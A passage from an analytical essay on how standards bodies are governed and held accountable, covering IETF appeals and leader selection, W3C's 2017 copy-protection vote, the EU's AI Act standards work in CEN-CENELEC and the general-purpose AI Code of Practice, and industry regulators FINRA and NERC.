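| Working group chair | Discuss it again with the group | Area directors |
| Area director | Try to settle it | Nominating committee, with the approval of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) |
| The whole IESG | Review and settle it | Same as for area directors |
| IAB | Annul an IESG decision, but not take a new one in its place | Nominating committee, with the approval of the Internet Society's trustees |
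| Internet Society's trustees | Consider only whether the rules themselves are inadequate | Partly the IETF |

The trustees of the Internet Society, the nonprofit that houses the IETF, are the closest thing the IETF has to an outside judge, but their role is narrow. In *This Review is for Everyone*, a discussion on a mailing list about internet history, one participant recalls that the trustees rejected an appeal because it did not challenge the rules themselves. The trustees are also not wholly outsiders, since the IETF selects some of them, although under its appointment procedure those trustees do not represent it on the board.

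The IAB can annul decisions made by people it approved, and the trustees approve the IAB's members. The IETF therefore has several layers of internal accountability but little outside oversight, since no agency has to approve its standards. The main outside check is that companies can decline to use the standards, which helps large software makers more than it helps their users.

Appeals must begin within two months of the decision becoming public. In February 2026, the IAB (2026) specified that an appellant must identify the IESG decision, the grounds for the appeal and the remedy sought. The IESG refuses to process appeals that break its formatting rules, including a ban on submissions available only through external links. Meeting these requirements is a small burden compared with the cost of an independent review at ICANN. But someone who objects to a protocol's social effects still has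 to present the objection as a claim of procedural or technical error.

*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft replacement for the 1996 rules, keeps the same appeals process and adds a note that those who decide an appeal need not hold all their discussions in public. The IETF changes its procedures much as it approves standards, with an open comment period and a decision by the IESG.

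The IESG can also waive a rule for a single standard after at least four weeks of public comment. Under Bradner's rules, however, a waiver cannot remove the requirements of openness, fairness and consensus, shorten a fixed waiting period, or affect the right of appeal. ICANN's bylaws did not similarly protect its accountability reviews, which the board postponed by resolution.

### A nominating committee drawn by lot

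The IETF selects its leaders through a nominating committee rather than an election. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) describes how the committee's ten voting volunteers, drawn at random, choose one candidate for each vacancy on the IESG and IAB. About half the positions come up for selection each year. The Internet Society's president appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote on candidates.

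The chair must announce the method of the draw in advance and use random data that nobody can know before the day of the draw, so that anyone can check the result. Sitting members of the IESG and IAB cannot volunteer. The 2020 rules required volunteers to have attended three of the last five IETF meetings. A 2023 update also lets people qualify through recent work as a working group chair or as an author of published standards documents.

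No more than two of the ten members chosen by the draw may have the same main employer. Without this limit, a company whose staff made up 30 per cent of a large pool could expect to win six or more seats about once in 21 years. The draw also avoids the dispute at ICANN over how many nominating delegates each group deserves, because no group has a fixed share.

The limit of two volunteers per employer does not cover whole industries, so five equipment makers with two volunteers each could fill the committee. Volunteers state their own affiliation, and one who changes jobs during the term keeps the seat even if the new employer then has three. The committee can vote on candidates with only seven members taking part. If it decides by simple majority, four people from two companies could then choose an area director, subject to the IAB's approval.

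A random draw also reflects the pool it comes from. That pool excludes people who cannot spare the time or money to take part regularly, and it is unlikely to include internet users who write no protocols.

### The 2018 reorganisation of the IETF's administration

The IETF needs money for meetings, staff and computer systems. From 2005 an administrative arrangement within the Internet Society handled this. In August 2018 the society created a limited liability company, the IETF Administration LLC, with itself as the only member. *Structure of the IETF Administrative Support Activity, Version 2.0* (Haberman, Hall and Livingood) defines the roles of the company's board, the executive director and the Internet Society.

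Budgets, contracts, fundraising and the management of staff moved to the company. The working groups, the IESG and the appeals stayed as they were. The company's board has five to seven directors:

- The nominating committee chooses three.
- The Internet Society's trustees appoint one.
- The IETF's chair, or someone else the IESG selects, fills another seat.
- The board can appoint up to two more.

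The IESG confirms the nominating committee's choices and the board's own appointments, so the people responsible for standards have a large say in who manages the money. The company has no authority over the standards, and its directors, employees and contractors cannot be voting members of the nominating committee.

The IETF separates fundraising from protocol approval because its sponsors include companies whose products depend on its decisions. If the same people did both, a sponsor could threaten to withdraw support over a technical dispute, or others could suspect that it had. Support from the Internet Society, which draws on income from the .org registry, also makes the IETF less dependent on these sponsors. But the company that raises the money, the IETF Administration LLC, still affects who takes part, because it sets meeting fees, and attending meetings is one way to qualify for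 the nominating committee.

### Members and objections at W3C

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded W3C in 1994. Its members are companies, universities, public bodies, charities and other organisations, which pay annual fees that vary with their size and country. Each member, whatever its size, has one representative and one vote on the Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed standards.

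W3C members can send their staff to working groups. Other people can join as "invited experts" if the group's chair and W3C's staff agree, and the public can comment on drafts. Anyone, including non-members and people without a vote, can formally object to a decision, and W3C must then consider the objection.

The members elect an Advisory Board, which advises on strategy and maintains W3C's rules of procedure. Until 2023 the Director, Berners-Lee, rather than any elected body, had the final say on formal objections, though in practice he left much of the work to W3C's staff. If 5 per cent of the Advisory Committee supported an appeal against his decision, the whole membership voted on it.

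### The vote on copy protection in 2017

Nobody had forced such a vote before the dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for a web page to pass encrypted video to a browser component that decrypts it. Streaming services wanted EME so that people could watch protected films without installing separate plug-ins. Its editors came from Google, Microsoft and Netflix.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights charity, objected mainly to the legal power the technology would give companies. US law restricts breaking digital locks even for some otherwise lawful purposes, so a company could threaten legal action against a researcher who exposed a security flaw or a programmer who adapted video for disabled viewers. EFF proposed that W3C's members promise not to use such laws against people who had broken no other law, but the members did not agree on a promise.

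Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July 2017. He argued that film companies would use copy protection whether or not W3C approved a standard, and that watching in a browser gave people more privacy and security than the alternatives. EFF gathered enough support for an appeal. In September W3C reported 108 votes for publishing the standard, 57 against and 20 abstentions. It published EME on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

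Excluding abstentions, 65.5 per cent of the votes were in favour. This was enough at W3C, where the appeal required only that more members approve the decision than reject it. Under the double vote at ISO and IEC, a result like this would have failed both parts, and the minority could have blocked the decision.

Only W3C members could force a vote or take part in one. The Free Software Foundation campaigned against EME and many individuals protested, but they could not appeal. EFF could appeal because it had paid to join, and its appeal led to a vote in which W3C had to count the opposition.

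Even a victory for EFF might have changed little. The main browsers already supported EME, and W3C could not have made them remove it. Refusing to approve EME would have denied it an official endorsement and perhaps strengthened EFF's position in bargaining over legal protection for researchers. W3C gave up that leverage when it approved EME without a binding promise of such protection.

### The 2023 change of legal form and the end of the Director's role

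For most of its history W3C was not a legal entity. Universities and a research consortium hosted it under a joint agreement. The last hosts were the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the United States, ERCIM in France, Keio University in Japan and Beihang University in China. On 1 January 2023 W3C became a US public-interest nonprofit, and its members elect most of its board of directors. The board is responsible for W3C's finances and legal duties, while standards review remains a separate process.

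In June 2023, new rules of procedure moved the final say on formal objections from the Director to a W3C Council. The council consists of W3C's chief executive, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the web's overall design. If it can't reach consensus, it decides by simple majority. W3C members can still force a vote on certain decisions.

This change improved internal accountability, because members elect most of the people who now judge objections but could not vote Berners-Lee out. The council must also explain its decisions in a report. But an objector who is not a member still has no vote in choosing the council. As a founder with no product to sell, Berners-Lee may have been more independent of the largest companies than a council whose members often work for them, although he sided with those companies in the EME dispute.

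### What each body does about large companies

The IETF restricts employers when it chooses leaders, while W3C does so through its votes and its elected bodies. W3C's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group can each have only one elected member with the same main affiliation. One company can therefore have at most two elected people on a council of about 20.

Neither body applies a similar limit to the working groups, where people write the standards. A large company can pay for someone to follow every W3C group, while a charity with one technical employee has to choose which to follow. In the IETF, people who have time to write a draft and test it in working software have a great advantage over those who can only comment. Both bodies usually print the affiliations of a document's authors or editors, as with Resnick and EME. These show which employers were represented in the writing,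 but not whether those employers agreed with one another or whose objections changed the text.

Open participation works best when the people affected by a standard can also judge it technically. A network operator who finds a fault in a protocol can report it to the IETF, and Resnick's principles require the group to answer the report even if the operator stops participating. The researchers who feared lawsuits over EME raised a legal objection, about how much risk other people should bear, and W3C settled it by a vote of its paying member organisations.

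## European standards for the AI Act: national delegations, industry experts and the Commission

In the European Union, if a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, states many duties in general terms and leaves the detail to such standards. Two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), are writing them. Only national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC, unlike in W3C, where companies can vote if they pay to join.

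### Votes, drafting and advice

CEN and CENELEC bring together 34 national standards bodies, as Euronews (2025) reports. Each body gathers companies, academics and other interested people in a "mirror committee", which decides the country's position. A delegation takes that position to the European committee and may not depart from it.

Experts write the text in working groups. National bodies appoint them, but in the groups the experts speak for themselves and their employers, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

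*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires the standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" participation by small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The EU funds one organisation to represent each of these four interests. These organisations can join technical discussions and comment on drafts but cannot vote, and the regulation does not include the adoption of a standard in its list of stages at which they should take part.

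The European Commission described the role of EU-funded stakeholder organisations in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Their average yearly EU funding ranges from €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation, ETUC, to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and it has to cover all their work on standards, not only AI. Small Business Standards also leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This may give it more influence than a vote would, because a working group's leader judges whether the group has reached consensus.

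### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Denmark's standards body runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight and cybersecurity. In 2025 it replaced this request with one that matched the final AI Act. The standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing.

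Before making a request, the Commission must consult the standards organisations and the four funded groups, and put the request to a committee of member states. The standards organisations then have a month to say whether they accept.

The standard on quality management, EN 18286, describes the procedures a provider of high-risk AI should use to control its own work. ISO and IEC already had a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard also became JTC 21's editor for the subject. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US companies pushed for Europe to use the existing text.

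Others objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, a company might weigh harm to people against its own lost profit. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act.

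A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. They normally vote again on the final text. The Commission then checks the standard against a list of criteria, such as whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. It has often hired consultants to do this for other laws, but it uses its own staff for AI.

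The Commission looks at the drafts before they are finished. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law but neither draft nor vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

EN 18286 completed the process in late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that it was the first standard for the AI Act to have its reference published in the Official Journal, more than three years after the Commission's first request. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on quality management. A provider still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight.

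### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's names and affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, and added people whom others had named in posts and a few from sources such as conference profiles.

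| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The organisation counted both corporations and consultancies as industry, which gave industry 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

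The sample is incomplete. The Commission told the organisation that more than 200 experts were involved, and the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of more than 300. The investigators could not confirm every claim of membership. Consultants have an obvious reason to mention JTC 21 online, since it may bring them clients, though the investigators saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to do so.

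In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform closed to the public, and the Commission did not give the number of replies or a breakdown.

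The two counts may differ largely because of how they treat consultants. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, industry has a majority only if consultants count as industry. If consultants could describe themselves as independents in the questionnaire, both counts could be roughly right. Even a full list of names would not show how many consultants represent industry, because they do not have to say publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

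A headcount also doesn't show who does the work. An official on one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of it and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert described people from seven countries making similar points in a meeting, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same manager. Both spoke anonymously, but a former representative of the European consumers' organisation BEUC also recalled experts from different countries defending comments from colleagues at the same company.

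The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is some evidence against outright capture, because the companies that wanted the international text did not get it. They lost partly because the Commission, which had to approve the result, said the international text would not be good enough. On questions where the Commission has no firm view, the experts with the most time probably have more influence.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents, much as the Commission does for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI. This is a good reason not to bar those companies, but it has little bearing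 on whether to name them. The Commission added that it would have to assess how disclosure affected the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce those sales.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored JTC 21, but not whether it could make the standards bodies more open. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's requests are not binding, so the Commission can decline.

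### Taking companies' direct votes away

The EU has a third recognised standards organisation, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), where companies can join and vote directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) restricted those votes, though it does not mention ETSI by name. Since 9 July 2023, only representatives of national standards bodies have been able to decide three things when the Commission has requested a standard:

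- whether to accept or refuse the request;
- whether to start the new pieces of work it needs;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard.

The Commission may send requests only to an organisation that follows this rule. A body that refused would lose its part in writing harmonised standards, so lawmakers could change how a private body votes without taking it over. The Commission also left ETSI out of its AI request of May 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory says the reported reason was that American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

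CEN and CENELEC already gave their votes to national bodies, so the change for them was smaller. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023), only national members from the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) may now take the three decisions. Britain's standards body can still take part in the work on AI but has no say in whether to adopt the standards.

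Corporate Europe Observatory examined three national bodies' mirror committees that publish their members, and industry made up more than half of each. Civil society had 2 of 89 members in Britain and 4 per cent in France. Because the members are published, these figures are firmer than the Observatory's count of JTC 21. They give some reason to doubt the claim in the regulation's preamble that national bodies are "best placed" to protect the public interest. A company with offices in several countries can also join several committees, and Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

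The national route still limits a large company's influence to some extent, because the company has to win the argument separately in each country, in committees where public authorities and local firms can oppose it. But consumer groups and unions also have to argue their case country by country, and few can afford to. The regulation removed companies' direct votes but did not give any to the four funded organisations.

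### The shortcuts of October 2025

The AI standards were due by August 2025, but in April 2025 CEN and CENELEC said the work would run into 2026. According to a 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, they expected the first standards in the second half of 2026, although the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. The presentation attributed the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

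ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the technical boards, which supervise committees such as JTC 21, postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October the boards adopted two exceptional measures. A small group of "already-active experts" would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

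Normally, the drafters can correct a text after the enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the corrected version. Under the second measure, JTC 21 leaves the comments for the standard's next edition. If a union finds a serious gap during the enquiry but the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard with the gap still in it.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the four funded organisations. They also said that the working groups would see each draft for "information and final comments" before an enquiry open to everyone.

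This reply is more convincing about the enquiry than about the drafting. National bodies still vote once on every standard, and the public can still comment. But the working groups, where organisations without votes have the most influence, comment on these six drafts instead of writing them. Choosing people who are already active also favours employers who can pay for their time. However, further delay would have left companies to interpret the Act on their own, which is hardest for small firms. The Commission had also pressed CEN and CENELEC to speed up.

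In July 2026 the EU removed much of the time pressure with an amending law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the law postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly so that standards could be ready. Companies still need time to adapt to a standard before it takes legal effect, but the case for skipping a vote is weaker than it was in October 2025.

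In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Under the proposal, companies could use some intermediate texts to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished, and other standards organisations could contribute in urgent or highly specialised cases. The proposal would also strengthen the duties to include civil society and to be transparent. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

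### A code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards do not cover the evaluation of frontier models. The 2024 paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* pointed out that no standards existed to ensure the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose AI, and proposed an EU taskforce to develop them. INCITS, a US standards committee, has since begun work on frontier AI. The EU's rules are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, which companies can choose to sign.

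Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission received 430 submissions at the start, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. Participants could comment on the drafts, but providers of general-purpose models also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend.

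Corporate Europe Observatory considered this process at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21, and repeated the criticism in *Coded for Privileged Access*. The companies did have better access. The chairs had a practical reason for holding separate workshops with them. The chairs needed to know what tests the developers could run, and the developers might not have told them in front of competitors and critics. Published notes of those workshops would have let others check whether a later change in the text came from a company's request.

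In one respect the Code gave companies less control than JTC 21 does, because its drafters did not work for them. But participants could not vote or appeal. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, decided in August 2025 that the Code was adequate. The process was also much faster than JTC 21's, taking about eight months from the first draft to the final text.

The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Their evaluations must be at least state of the art and make a serious attempt to bring out what a model can do, including what a skilled person could do by misusing it. Testers must have enough access, time and computing power. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified. Providers report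 the results to the Commission's AI Office.

These rules cover much of what an evaluation standard would need, but they leave important choices to the provider, which selects the outside evaluator and defines the levels of risk it will accept, subject to the AI Office's supervision. The term "state of the art" also does not specify a procedure, so two providers could both comply using tests whose results cannot be compared.

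Other parts of the chapter also need interpretation. Providers must divide responsibility for risk among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, explains how to do this and includes a detailed checklist. The Ombudsman is examining possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, including in energy-use reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

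### What can be done about a defective standard

The Commission has its greatest power before it publishes a standard's reference. If the standard falls short of the law, the Commission can refuse to publish the reference or can publish it with restrictions. It says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. The AI Act also lets it write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

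A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, before or after the Commission publishes its reference. The Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference, and withdrawal also goes through a committee of member states. A consumer group or a union cannot use this procedure itself and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

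The Court of Justice has made standards less private in two rulings. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, so it can interpret the standard's text. It also expected the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, even though standards bodies sell them.

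The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference is published, so the public has no similar right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Ombudsman believes the Court left that question open. Someone who wants to challenge a standard may need the minutes to find out which objections the drafters heard and why they rejected them.

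EU courts can annul an unlawful Commission decision, including a decision to publish a reference to a standard. Companies and associations must normally show that the decision affects them directly, which is difficult for a group that represents the public at large. Companies that follow a defective standard keep their presumption of conformity unless a court annuls the decision or the Commission withdraws the reference.

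## FINRA and NERC: industry bodies whose rules a government agency must approve

The European Commission can refuse to recognise a harmonised standard, but it does not approve the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does the same for the companies that run the power grid. Each needs a federal agency's approval for its rules, including those on how it fills its board or counts its votes.

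### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association, and in practice FINRA is the only one open to them. A broker that leaves FINRA therefore has to give up most of its business, whereas a country-code manager who dislikes a ccNSO policy can resign from the ccNSO and keep operating.

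The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC must approve the change if it is consistent with the securities laws and reject it otherwise. Some changes, including many new fees, take effect on filing, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also add, delete or amend FINRA rules on its own initiative, after a public rulemaking. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

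FINRA's by-laws (*Composition and Qualifications of the Board*) require 16 to 25 governors, with more public governors than industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization. The numbers have changed since FINRA's first board in 2007, which included FINRA's chief executive and the head of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm.

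| Board | Public | Industry | Chief executives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, after the merger that created FINRA | 11 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| September 2024 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 24 |
| Current | 11 | 10 | 1 | 22 |

Public governors have outnumbered industry governors on all three boards, but have held a majority of seats only on the second. They hold exactly half the seats on the current board, and its chair is an industry governor.

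Member firms elect seven of the 22 governors, according to FINRA. Firms with up to 150 registered staff choose three, firms with 151 to 499 choose one, and larger firms choose three. The board appoints all 11 public governors and the other three industry governors from candidates put forward by its nominating committee. Lynn's 2002 proposal for ICANN would likewise have given sitting directors great control over their successors.

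*FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, the bar association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, argues that public governors often arrive after long careers in the securities industry and that the board seldom includes a recognised advocate for investors. Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds* reports that the lawyers had concerns about five of the 13 public governors. The complaint was already familiar when InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) took it up.

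FINRA's current list gives them some support. One public governor was chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and another was chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. The general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund represents a large investor's point of view, but FINRA lists nobody as belonging to an organisation for small investors. A rule against current business ties still allows people who have spent their careers in the industry, and they may know best where brokers cut corners.

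### The pricing scandal of the 1990s

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the firms that traded on it. Dealers known as market makers quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that market makers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. The gap between the prices at which they bought and sold therefore rarely fell below a quarter of a dollar. If competition would have narrowed the gap to an eighth, an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid $125 too much.

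NASD asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to examine its structure. In 1995 the committee recommended separating the regulator from the market. NASD became a parent company with two subsidiaries, one to run Nasdaq and another, NASD Regulation, to supervise brokers. The committee also wanted a majority of public members on the parent's board.

The SEC reported in August 1996 that market makers had followed a pricing convention that harmed investors, that NASD had failed to act adequately on evidence of it, and that the market makers had too much influence over NASD's regulatory work. It censured NASD, which agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. NASD later sold Nasdaq.

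Unlike ICANN's 2002 reform, this one took power from the insiders who had held it. The difference was largely due to outside pressure. NASD's own committee proposed the separation, but by then the SEC and the Justice Department were investigating and investors had sued the market makers, so NASD could hardly have kept its old structure.

### The 2007 merger and the loss of a common vote

On 30 July 2007, NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, and the combined body became FINRA. The SEC approved changes to NASD's by-laws as part of the merger (SEC, 2008).

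NASD's members had approved the changes in January 2007. Until then each firm, whatever its size, had one vote in contests for the elected industry seats. Most members were small firms, which could have won all of those seats by voting together. Under the new by-laws each firm votes only for the governors in its own size class. Small firms are guaranteed three seats but cannot win more. The largest firms also have three, although there are far fewer of them.

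NASD offered every member $35,000 as part of the merger. Standard Investment Chartered, a small Californian broker, sued. It alleged that NASD had unfairly obtained members' consent to weaker voting rights by misleadingly telling them that tax law did not allow a larger payment. In 2011 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether NASD had misled anyone. It held that an SRO is immune from private claims for damages over its regulatory functions, which included amending the by-laws for this merger. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

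For small firms, the SEC's approval was the main outside check on the merger. A court would usually hear a claim that a company's managers misled shareholders in a vote, but NASD had the kind of immunity that protects public officials. This limit on members' ability to sue is one drawback of making an industry body part of a regulatory system.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

A later case limited what FINRA can do before the SEC reviews it. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, had misappropriated customers' money and charged unreasonable fees. The panel ordered the firm expelled and told it to stop these practices. FINRA's enforcement staff later alleged that Alpine had disobeyed, and began an expedited case that could have led to its immediate expulsion. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but might have gone out of business while waiting.

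Alpine argued that FINRA was exercising government power unconstitutionally. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that a private body cannot expel a firm from an industry before the government has reviewed the decision. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the time to seek review had run out. But it let the expedited hearing continue, despite Alpine's objection to the way FINRA appoints its officers. One of the three judges would have stopped FINRA's case altogether.

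The ruling was preliminary and covered expulsion, not fines or rule-making. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the rest of the dispute to the lower courts. Within those limits, the decision suggests that an industry body with compulsory membership may need the agency's review to act lawfully.

### NERC's segments and the limits of FERC's power

NERC writes standards for how grid companies should prevent blackouts, for example by keeping trees away from power lines and training control-room staff. Companies followed them voluntarily until Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the body that writes binding standards.

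FERC has less power over these standards than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. It can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject, but it cannot write or change the text itself. In March, for instance, FERC (2026) approved a new cybersecurity standard as NERC had worded it.

Before FERC sees a standard, NERC's members vote on it in ten segments. Anyone who qualifies for a segment can register as a voter. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure:

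1. NERC publishes a draft for at least 45 days of comment. Registered voters have the first 30 days to join the pool for that draft.
2. The pool votes in the last ten days. At least 75 per cent of its members must respond, and the draft needs two-thirds of the weighted segment vote.
3. If the draft fails, the drafting team normally revises it and holds another ballot.
4. After a final ballot, NERC's board of independent trustees decides whether to adopt the standard and file it with FERC.

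A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1. In a smaller segment, each voter adds a tenth. Abstentions and votes against without comments do not count towards the result. ISO and IEC similarly disregard objections that give no technical reasons.

NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary* reports the vote on a revision of the standard for protecting substations from physical attack. Of the 337 people in the ballot pool, 283 responded, enough for a quorum, and 255 cast votes that counted.

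| Segment | Votes counted | In favour | Segment's weight | Weighted vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 74 | 43 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Regional grid operators | 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Suppliers to customers | 59 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Utilities that depend on others' lines | 11 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Generators | 55 | 29 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Brokers and marketers | 42 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
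| Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small electricity users | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Governments and regulators | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Total | 255 | 147 | 6.4 | 3.89 |

Dividing 3.89 by 6.4 gives 60.8 per cent. The draft needed two-thirds, or 4.27, so it failed.

If another 100 transmission owners had joined the pool and all voted yes, a simple count would have shown 247 of 355 votes in favour, or 70 per cent. But the transmission owners' weight would still have been 1. Their share in favour would have risen from 43 of 74 to 143 of 174, adding only 0.24 to the total, and the draft would still have failed with 64.5 per cent. A large segment therefore gains no extra weight from its size, but it can affect the result more if its members vote the same way. If the 31 transmission owners who opposed this draft had all supported it,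 it would have passed with 67.3 per cent.

The formula protects small groups only if their members vote. The one small user who voted had more than seven times the influence of a single transmission owner. But the only large user in the pool did not respond, so customers had a weight of 0.1 out of the 6.4 available, or less than 2 per cent. The five segments for companies that carry, generate, supply or trade electricity had 78 per cent. Either customer segment would get its full weight with ten voters, but both have long had too few members. NERC reports that the number of registered voters fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024.

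Electricity users can find it hard to take part because of the workload. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) estimates that each voting organisation spends ten hours responding to a proposed standard in each round of balloting. A grid company can justify the time because it has to comply with the resulting standard. A consumer group would need to follow many proposals to have a steady influence.

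### When the members vote no

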